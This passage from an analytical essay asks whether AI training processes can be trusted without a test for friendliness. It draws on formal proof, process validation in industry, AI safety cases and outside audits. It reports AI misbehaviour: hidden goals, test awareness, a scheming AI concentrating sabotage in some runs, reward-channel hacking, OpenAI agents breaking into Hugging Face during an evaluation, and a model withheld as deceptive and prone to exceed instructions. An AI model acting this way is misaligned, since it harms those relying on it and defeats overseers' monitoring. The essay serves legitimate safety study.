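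Examining a model's internals gives weaker results when researchers don't know what to look for. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden goal that ordinary questioning did not reveal, and found an internal feature connected with it. But Anthropic was unsure whether the feature would have helped auditors who did not know the goal. In the auditing trials on planted faults, tools for looking inside helped mainly with the easier models. For Mythos 5, the internal evidence only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements might not match its internal state. The probes for evaluation awareness did better than chance, but a probe scoring 0.7 would rank an ordinary prompt above a test prompt three times in ten.

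Even an accurate reading of a model's internals may not reveal its character. Earlier researchers had found that beliefs implanted with artificial documents often resemble genuine knowledge inside the model. That was one reason to expect Jose and Stastny's documents to work, but the model became worse.

Interpretability also needs a criterion. To build a probe for lying, researchers collect cases where they know a model lied and cases where they know it did not, then look for what distinguishes them. People can often supply such cases by checking statements against the facts, but they can't supply examples of the internal states that go with friendliness in a very powerful AI. Karnofsky suggests that if people could be sure an AI was not deceiving them, they could get around this problem by asking it whether it, or another AI, would take power given the chance. That would help greatly against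 a scheming AI, but it would not expose one that honestly expected to do good and was wrong about what is good for people.

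## Proof and design from theory

Developers learned about the odd traits of their language models only by testing the finished models. Yudkowsky wanted the makers of a Friendly AI to know beforehand what they would get. The defender in the LessWrong thread agreed that theory should establish that the AI will be right, and that tests should only check the theory's assumptions. Yudkowsky used the computer chip as an example of how this might work.

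### Proving a chip correct

A manufacturer cannot patch a faulty chip after selling it, so engineers prove mathematically that the design is correct. Yudkowsky described the method in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006, when a chip might have 155 million transistors. An engineer chooses the next lemma (an intermediate result), a complex program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step. The complex program could not find the whole proof alone, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Human mathematicians can find their way through such a search, but they make mistakes.

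Checking by machine matters most when a proof is long. If each step of an informal argument has one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, ten steps will all be right 99.9% of the time, but ten thousand steps only 37% of the time. In a formal proof, a machine can check every step against the same few rules. If the rules are consistent and the checker works, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could use such proofs when rewriting its own code. By proving each change correct, it could keep its goals through thousands of changes. If it only judged each change to be probably safe, the small risks would add up, and its goals might end up quite different.

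The philosopher Colin Allen objected to this picture of engineering in his reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later version of the chapter. He pointed out that engineers start with inherited designs as well as a target, and that they always modify those designs through repeated testing and refinement. He is right about how engineers arrive at a design, but a proof applies to the final design however they arrived at it. His objection is therefore stronger against designing an AI from theory than against proving things about it.

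The history of bridges supports both designing from theory and learning from failures. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. They credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with reducing the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials presumably helped too, and engineers learned which theories to believe partly by seeing which bridges collapsed.

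### The conversation of 2013

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* records a 2013 discussion about whether developers have to design an AI for friendliness from the start. Yudkowsky and his colleague Luke Muehlhauser explained their plans to Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky said he did not know of a technique that could turn a powerful cognitive engine "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI, or how one would work. He allowed that such a technique might exist, but thought it too optimistic to count on one.

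Steinhardt thought that the more safety research people did, the later in an AI's development they could add safety. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained, say, a vision system whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. He would accept a vision system trained on data in a Friendly AI, because it would supply beliefs and make no decisions. He worried about opaque parts that choose actions, above all actions that change the AI's own code. So even on his view, people would need strict guarantees for only some of the system.

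He also trusted statistical guarantees "to do what the guarantee actually says". If 1,000 draws from a barrel whose contents stay the same are all good, he would expect the next draw to fail less than one time in 1,000. But running an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world is not drawing from the same barrel again. Becoming superintelligent would also change conditions that nobody could have varied beforehand. He didn't believe statistical testing could justify even 90% confidence in such a system.

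Developers have since mostly worked in the order Yudkowsky distrusted, first training a large network on text and then training it further to behave well. The results are good enough for everyday use, which is some evidence for Steinhardt's sliding scale. But Yudkowsky's doubt was about much more powerful systems, and it remains unresolved.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A formal proof about a program needs a specification of what the program should do and a model of the world it runs in. The proof shows that the program meets the specification if the world matches the model.

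Suppose a hospital wants a machine that gives patients painkillers on request but never an overdose. Its makers specify that a patient may get at most four pills per calendar day. The program sets a counter to zero at midnight. When the patient asks for a pill, the program checks the counter, and only if it is below four does the program release a pill and add one to the counter.

The proof is short. At midnight the counter is zero. It goes up only when it is three or less, and only by one, so it never exceeds four. Because the counter equals the number of pills released since midnight, the patient never gets more than four in a day. The proof is valid, but a patient who asks for four pills just before midnight and four just after gets eight within minutes.

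The makers can change "calendar day" to "any period of 24 hours", rewrite the program and prove that it meets the new specification. But they will do so only if somebody recognises eight pills at once as an overdose, which the proof gave them no reason to suspect. The new specification is also faulty, because a machine that never releases any pills meets it. The model of the world may be wrong too, because it assumes that each command releases one pill, and sometimes two stick together.

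The machine counts against R1, the critics' premise that trust in a process requires checked results. Before anyone had tested such a machine, people could have good reason to believe that the first one would keep to its limit. They would still have to check the assumptions, for instance by watching the pills come out.

The machine does not help in this way to meet the demand for a criterion, which now applies to the specification. A proof needs an even more exact criterion than a test does. Labelled photographs are enough to test a program that recognises cats, but a proof would require a formal definition of a cat. The lack of a definition of friendliness is therefore a serious obstacle to a proof, though it matters little for a test. It is also why a formally specified procedure for extracting people's values would not be "right by definition".

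Yudkowsky saw this problem early. In *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005), he proposed to define friendliness as an invariant, a property that an AI provably keeps however often it rewrites itself. He then imagined makers who prove that their AI will always maximise its "reward channel", by which they mean the signal from a big green button. The AI might change the channel to refer to an internal counter that it can easily increase. The theorem would still hold, but the makers "would have proved something unhelpful".

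His remedy was to have the AI examine the entire process that created it, including the programmers' fallible reasoning, and report anything a human would call a mistake. He hoped for perhaps 90% confidence in this part and admitted he was still trying to work out how to do it. An AI might well notice something like the midnight fault. But its idea of a mistake would come from the process it was examining, so the makers would need an independent reason to trust that idea, just as Roxanne needed one to trust her fuel gauge.

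Cryptographers have met similar problems in practice. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979, with a proof that breaking it was as hard as factoring a very large number. Nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest also soon noticed that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message. Other attackers measure the electricity a computer uses while it decrypts, which security proofs usually don't cover. In 2007, cryptographers published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof that turned out to be wrong, and others broke the scheme two years later.

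MIRI concluded that a Friendly AI might work if people proved it correct and definitely would not if they didn't. The cases from cryptography support the first claim but not the second, and plenty of software works although nobody has proved anything about it. MIRI's remark that friendliness is harder to specify than security is more convincing, since specifying friendliness requires a lot of philosophy. Flaws in the specification would also be harder to find than flaws in cryptographic systems, because cryptographers publish their systems and invite attacks, and a successful attack is easy to recognise.

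### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever gives a certain output, not properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. Some people think this makes proofs of friendliness impossible.

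The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard argument. For example, suppose a checker can tell whether any given program would ever output the command to open the gates of a certain dam.

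1. Take any program M and any input w. Someone wants to know whether M stops when it runs on w.
2. Write a new program, N, that first simulates M running on w and shows none of M's output. If the simulation stops, N outputs the command to open the gates.
3. If M stops on w, N will give the command. If M runs for ever, N never gets that far.
4. Apply the checker to N. Its answer reveals whether M stops on w.

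The checker would therefore solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable, so it can't exist. The same argument works for any other property of this kind. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give a more direct version in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. If a perfect checker of alignment existed, someone could write an AI that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

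Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. A program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly never open a dam, and the proof about the pill machine is still sound. A checker may also answer "don't know" for some programs, and people can refuse to run those, as Christiano's side replied to Wentworth. The theorem is an obstacle for someone who has to judge any AI they are given, but someone who can choose what to build can get around it. This fits Yudkowsky's advice to design for friendliness from the start.

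The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. If a network always finishes and takes an input of L bits, people could in principle try all 2^L inputs. This doesn't help much in practice, since even Yudkowsky's small black-and-white image allows 2^65,536 inputs.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021, partly from Rice's theorem, that nobody can decide in general whether an AI would harm people or whether people could contain it. Fox (2024) disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that the theorem can't in general settle whether people could decide if an arbitrary machine is contained or moral, so it may be possible to decide. One reason to be wary of applying the theorem to friendliness is that it covers what a program computes, while an AI's friendliness also depends on what its outputs are connected to. For example,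 a command to open a dam's gates does no harm if the output isn't connected to a dam.

### Systems that people build to be provable

Melo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that alignment should be a guaranteed property of an AI's architecture. Engineers would first prove that each of a finite set of parts has some property, and that each of a finite set of ways to combine parts preserves it. They could then build infinitely many different systems from these, all of which would have the property.

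Melo and colleagues illustrate this with the property of always finishing. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers finishes. The guarantee can fail when engineers turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop, because the loop may never end. A counter that stops the system after a fixed number of rounds restores the guarantee.

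Melo and colleagues add a filter to get from guaranteed finishing to alignment. A program J, the judge, receives the AI's input and proposed output and returns true or false. If J returns true, the system releases the proposed output; otherwise, it gives a stock output that J accepts. As long as the AI and the judge always finish, every output the system gives satisfies J, even if nobody understands the AI.

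This is a short but real proof about a system with an opaque part. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main practical difficulty, and that being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned. With a bad judge, the same construction yields a provably misaligned system.

Programs that each finish running can easily be combined into one that also finishes, but combining harmless programs often doesn't produce a harmless one. For example, one program may tell neighbours when a family is on holiday, and another may teach locksmiths to open a certain lock. Each may be harmless by itself, but together they could help a burglar. Similarly, a judge that looks at one output at a time may approve every step of a harmful plan. Engineers would have to prove that their ways of combining parts preserve harmlessness, which would require a definition of harm that covers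 whole plans.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues gave this kind of research a common framework in 2024. They call an AI guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or at least gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

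The framework applies however people made the AI, even if nobody can interpret it. This partly answers Yudkowsky's 2013 doubt, because the framework puts the arbitrary engine behind a gate instead of turning it into a Friendly AI. He had allowed for something similar in the same conversation, saying that if part of a system only had to produce proofs, he did not care where they came from, so long as the source wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could escape confinement. People who use such a gate must still trust whoever built it, even though they don't need to trust the process that produced the AI.

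In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, later co-authors of Dalrymple's, called it too pessimistic to accept that advanced AI must be a black box. Instead of relying on the opaque network, they wanted researchers to extract what it had learned and put it into a form that people can reason about mathematically. This form would be much easier to verify, but it would not supply a specification.

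The best-known attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. At the time, ARIA believed people could eventually build auditable models of all "the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing".

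Its plans have since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the best general-purpose AI had advanced so fast that it made little sense to fund specialised systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose method. Since May 2026, ARIA has concentrated on tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work, and on using them for cybersecurity. ARIA cites Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of what such agents can do. It rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

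ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress, so the change isn't evidence that anyone tried and failed to model human flourishing. Still, proof is most likely to succeed in the new work, because people can often state exactly what a piece of software should do, and its environment is largely other software.

### Modelling the world and the people in it

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε per step, an AI that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1% per day, this lower bound is 97% for a month but only 2.6% for ten years. The guarantee is much more useful for short periods, and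 Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time and checking it again before extending the period. They also want monitors that look for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system. But people can estimate ε only by comparing the model with the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But the AI's own model might be accurate and still be as hard to read as the rest of the AI, and the verifier needs a model that people have reason to trust. Their better reply is that every way of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly, so that outsiders can challenge them.

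People are harder to model than machines. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret, since such a model would itself be a general AI. They propose listing a range of things that people might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. The range is hard to choose, because hardly any of the AI's advice will pass if it includes every foolish or malicious use, and the proof doesn't cover any use it leaves out. Even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws alone.

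The specification raises the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague and that measurable substitutes for it tend to fail when a capable system pursues them. For example, an AI that has to keep reported injuries low might make injuries harder to report. Engineers could train a neural network to classify harm from examples and use that network in the specification. The proof would then be only as reliable as the network, and people would have to test the network against cases they could already judge.

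For limited tasks, however, engineers may not need a general definition of harm, because they have to recognise only one kind of bad outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted area. These guarantees would be worth having even if nobody ever specified friendliness, because they hold whatever the AI wants, provided the equipment behaves as modelled.

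Such guarantees are also easy to overrate. A synthesiser that provably rejects every sequence on a list will still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. To prevent this, its makers would need a model of which molecules cause disease, which would again require modelling the human body. A computer with a provably secure login will still admit an AI that has persuaded an employee to reveal a password.

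## Process certification in industry and safety cases for AI

Makers of medical devices rely on process-level assurance without the kind of proof that chip designers use. A surgeon can't test a scalpel for bacteria before using it, because the test would contaminate it, so the surgeon relies on how the manufacturer packed and sterilised it. Regulators have detailed rules about when such trust is reasonable, and AI developers have begun to borrow from these rules.

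### Products that nobody can inspect one by one

Under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, a maker that can't verify a process's output by measuring it afterwards must validate the process itself. This means showing that the process can achieve the planned results, and the maker must revalidate it periodically. ISO 13485, a related standard for medical devices, extends this duty to outputs that the maker could check but doesn't. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* incorporated ISO 13485 into the agency's rules for devices on 2 February 2026. The previous US rule already required makers to validate processes whose output they couldn't verify.

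The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), the main American guidance for drugs, defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through commercial production, to establish scientific evidence that the process can consistently deliver a good product. Manufacturers had often treated three good batches in a row as enough, but by the rule for clean records, that result still allows a failure rate of up to 63%. ISPE (2016), a society of pharmaceutical engineers, lists three stages in the newer approach: process design, process performance qualification and continued process verification. In these stages, the manufacturer works out why the process succeeds, shows that it succeeds in the real factory, and keeps checking it for as long as production lasts.

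Suppose a company packs scalpels in pouches of paper and plastic film, then sterilises them with steam. A machine seals each pouch by pressing its edges together between heated bars. If the bars are too cool, the seal has gaps that let bacteria in, and if they are too hot, the pouch tears when a nurse opens it. Measuring a seal's strength requires pulling it apart, so the company can't sell the pouches it has tested.

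The engineers first make pouches at many combinations of temperature, pressure and time, and tear them open. If they get good seals between 130 and 150 degrees, they might set the machine to 140 and allow it to drift between 135 and 145. They then test pouches made at the worst combinations these limits permit, and after that pouches from ordinary production, with different operators and rolls of film. If 299 randomly chosen pouches all hold, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% are defective.

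Measuring seal strength can reveal more than counting how many seals pass. Suppose a seal needs a strength of 1.5 newtons, and the pouches average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The required strength is five standard deviations below the average. If the strengths follow a bell curve, fewer than one seal in three million will be too weak. But a bell curve doesn't describe pouches with a wrinkle across the seal, so the company has to look for wrinkles as well.

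During production, sensors record the machine's temperature, pressure and timing, and staff set aside any pouch made outside the limits. They also continue to run destructive tests on a sample from each batch. If the company buys film from a new supplier, the engineers validate the process again, because their evidence was about the old film.

Sterilisation relies even more on theory. A common target is at most one chance in a million that a microbe survives on an item, and the company would need three million clean items to show this by testing. Engineers instead expose a million hardy spores to steam for short periods and count the survivors. If the steam kills nine-tenths of them every two minutes, 100,000 are alive after two minutes, 1,000 after six and about one after twelve. If the same rule holds for 24 minutes, the expected result is one surviving spore in a million items. Nobody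 has observed a survival rate that low, but people believe it because the rule held wherever they could count survivors and because they understand how heat kills spores. The rule can fail if dirt shields some of the spores, so the company also has to control how clean the scalpels are beforehand.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that people can trust a process only as far as they have tested its products. But the engineers could extend their rule only because they could recognise a living spore. These industries can't test every unit, but they can tell whether a unit they test is good. Nobody has an equivalent test for an AI that is meant to understand friendliness better than its makers.

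The comparison with AI is also imperfect because an AI developer can copy a finished model exactly, and so doesn't share the pouch maker's worry that the next pouch will differ from the last. The developer's problem is that the same model will be used in new situations. And a new model is a much bigger change than a new roll of film, so by the pouch maker's standards the developer would have to validate the process again for every model.

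Process certification also assumes that someone has specified the right product. An old criticism of ISO 9001 is that a company could be certified for making concrete life jackets, provided it made them all to the same specification.

### What the rules for aviation software achieve

Aviation software is closer to AI than pouches are, because its makers can copy it perfectly and its faults lie in the design. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels, A to E, by how much harm a failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, has 71 objectives, and level D has 26. Many of the objectives concern how engineers work. For example, engineers must be able to trace code to written requirements, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must check much of the work.

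Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when two conditions both hold, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each false in turn. With ten conditions, engineers may need as few as 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

Regulators accept level A software in systems that should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate that nobody can confirm by testing. But under the standard, meeting level A does not imply any particular failure rate. Engineers have long disagreed about what the steps achieve. In 2007 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that following a good process is not enough, and that developers should make explicit claims about a system's dependability and support them with evidence. Michael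 Holloway, a NASA researcher, later tried to write out the argument that the standard leaves unstated.

Defenders of the standard point out that airliners have flown an enormous number of hours with very few accidents caused by faulty code. This record is strong evidence that the whole practice works, but weaker evidence for any particular step, because aircraft makers also employ experienced engineers, install backup systems and rely on pilots to take over.

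Process certification also has a better record with code than with specifications. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, flight-control software relying on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software met its requirements, which were themselves dangerous.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby have suggested another way to understand the steps, as evidence that a program has no dangerous faults at all. If a careful process gives a 90% chance of this, the chance of no failure is at least 90% over any number of hours, because a program without faults never fails. Testing alone could never establish this. If a faulty program would fail once in 100,000 hours on average, it has only a 5% chance of running for 300,000 hours without failing, so a test run of that length with no failures raises the chance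 that the program has no faults from 90% to more than 99%.

The argument shows how process evidence and test evidence can support each other, but the 90% needs a source. In aviation, it could come from earlier programs engineers made the same way, whose faults eventually came to light. A developer of friendly AI would need a record of earlier AIs that somebody had correctly judged to be friendly.

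### A safety case built on debate

The explicit claims and evidence that the National Research Council's committee wanted are the main parts of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It criticises current alignment safety cases for departing from the practice of the industries that developed the method.

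In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted such an argument for a hypothetical AI slightly better than people at AI research. They describe it as the first sketch whose main evidence is theory about training instead of test results. It is therefore one of the most serious attempts to support P3, the claim that people can have good reason to trust a process even if they can't recognise a good product.

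The AI works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper and reset the data centre. The AI's developers have trained it through debates in which one player, the prover, breaks an answer into smaller claims and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. A program that imitates human judges decides the smallest claims, and the training rewards the players based on those decisions. The developers want rules under which neither player can gain by being dishonest once both play as well as they can. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers.

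| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption or gap | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible | A proof that good players can exist, and signs that more training brings little gain | The AI has not held back good strategies to avoid having training reinforce them | Process, with some observation of the product |
| An AI that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers | A proof about the rules of debate, and trial debates with known answers | Human judges make few systematic mistakes | Process |
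| Its error rate stays low in use | Training continues during use | Retraining is frequent enough | Process |
| So few errors can't cause serious harm | An analysis of possible attacks, and a count of the bad actions each would take | Separate runs can't coordinate | Limiting harm |

Buhl and colleagues use debate because they can't check the AI's answers directly. They compare the debate with an imaginary process that would follow every argument and counterargument and ask human judges about each. This process would be far too large to run in practice, but they assume its answers would mostly be true. A real debate follows only one path through these arguments, just as a game of Go follows only one sequence of moves, but the winner of one game between strong players is still probably the better player.

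The known weakness of debate is that an argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope that new debate rules will make such arguments a losing strategy. In experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but by 2025 this benefit had not carried over to debates where debaters and judges had much the same information.

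The human judges are another weak point. Developers could check the judges' verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but Buhl and colleagues accept that people who judge well there may not judge well on questions without known answers. They reduce the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgements, which makes the argument more credible for AI research but also rules out most questions about what is friendly.

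The last claim depends on how the bad actions are distributed across runs. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions in a single run. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 in one run is less than one in a million. But a scheming AI could concentrate its bad actions in certain runs. An average of ten per run still allows 30 in as many as a third of the runs. Continued training is supposed to stop such a burst, but it can do so only if the judges notice the burst or the checks on the finished paper catch it.

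Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They don't know how to guarantee that an AI hasn't held back good strategies, and they leave the evidence for two supporting claims blank. Even if the four claims in the table were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. The sketch also covers only settings where serious harm requires many bad actions, and Buhl and colleagues doubt that this will hold for the most dangerous systems.

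### OpenAI's guidelines

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It thinks it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop new complexities at each level of capability.

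卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the guidelines in detail. Some of the proposed evidence concerns the process. Staff and AI agents review the training data, adjust the programs that score the model, and repair tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Other evidence comes from watching the product. OpenAI wants monitors that catch known kinds of misbehaviour and checks for models that adapt to being tested. The remaining measures limit harm if the process and the monitoring both fail. Models run in isolated environments, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time.

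The guidelines also require a colleague who did not write the safety case to produce a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. This is a sensible way to find weak arguments, although everyone involved works for the company that wants to finish the training.

By November OpenAI had explained, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it relies heavily on security and isolation during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It keeps frontier models off the live internet during training and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A failed attempt is some evidence that the barriers work, at least against models no more capable than those that tried. This part of the argument needs no criterion for friendliness, because anyone can tell whether a model has reached the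 internet.

Tests of the product itself have also stopped a release. In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a news report that OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. That is reasonable, but passing the tests after repeated retraining would be weaker evidence of alignment than passing on the first attempt.

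### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes claims about actual models. One of its central claims is that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive in them. A separate claim covers "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic gives four arguments for the claim about pervasive misalignment, then considers what would happen if a model were misaligned after all.

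| Anthropic's claim | Rests on |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely | Track record of the process |
| Experience with adversarially designed training makes it somewhat unlikely | Trials of training processes |
| The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it | Process |
| The alignment assessment makes it unlikely | Tests of the product |
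| Catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Limiting harm |
| Catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Limiting harm |

Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but these overlap. Earlier models count in favour of the process only if they were not misaligned, and Anthropic's evidence for that comes partly from earlier assessments of the same kind. If those assessments had the same blind spot as the new one, so would the track record. Long use of the earlier models helps, because serious faults have had more chances to appear.

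The argument from these models' own training is weaker still, because Anthropic later failed to trace the biased reasoning of Mythos 5, one of the models the assessment covers, to any single cause in its training. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, which weakens the alignment assessment too. The company therefore has good reason to keep several lines of argument, but the last one, which relies on safeguards, is least certain in the most serious case, where a model is misaligned in most situations and nobody knows. Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would then be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

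The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. An AI may well find mistakes in an argument, and people can check any mistake it points out. Its approval is much weaker evidence, because an unfriendly AI might also approve, just as a knave would also claim to be a knight.

Even a sound argument about a process fails if the company doesn't follow the process. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons were off for 11 months, in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that the company downgraded its February verdict. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but anyone who relied on the February verdict was trusting a safeguard that was partly switched off.

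### Outside reviewers

In all these cases, the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether they are good enough, while competing with other companies to release models. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued that AI companies need redundant safeguards like those at nuclear plants and airports (The News, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). Developers have responded to such criticism by inviting outsiders to check their work.

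The evaluator METR has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR also had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement shows that outside review can be more than a formality.

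Reviewers can learn more if they work inside the company. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes an agreement that gives METR's staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, tools and systems, but not to some secrets, such as its model designs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September 2026. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

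Apollo's assignment combines the kinds of evidence found in a safety case. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The training question concerns the process, the questions about tests and internal use concern the product, and the monitoring question concerns whether people could step in. Subversion is much narrower than unfriendliness, so assessors have a better chance of recognising it.

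The terms offer less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the assessors' staff and choose which OpenAI employees they speak to. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but other critics make similar complaints. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

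OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Readers would then know that the report is incomplete, but they still couldn't judge the missing evidence themselves.

Auditors would still face difficulties with better access. When outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, they spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes them admitting that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An auditor who relies on an AI to find misbehaviour needs a way to check that AI. Independence also doesn't help an auditor recognise a fault that nobody understands, although it removes the developer's motive to overlook one.

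Outsiders can check whether a company has done what it claims, even if they have no criterion for friendliness. They can find out whether the filters were on, whether staff answered the alerts and whether a leader's veto stopped a run. Medical device inspectors routinely do this kind of work. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety practices.
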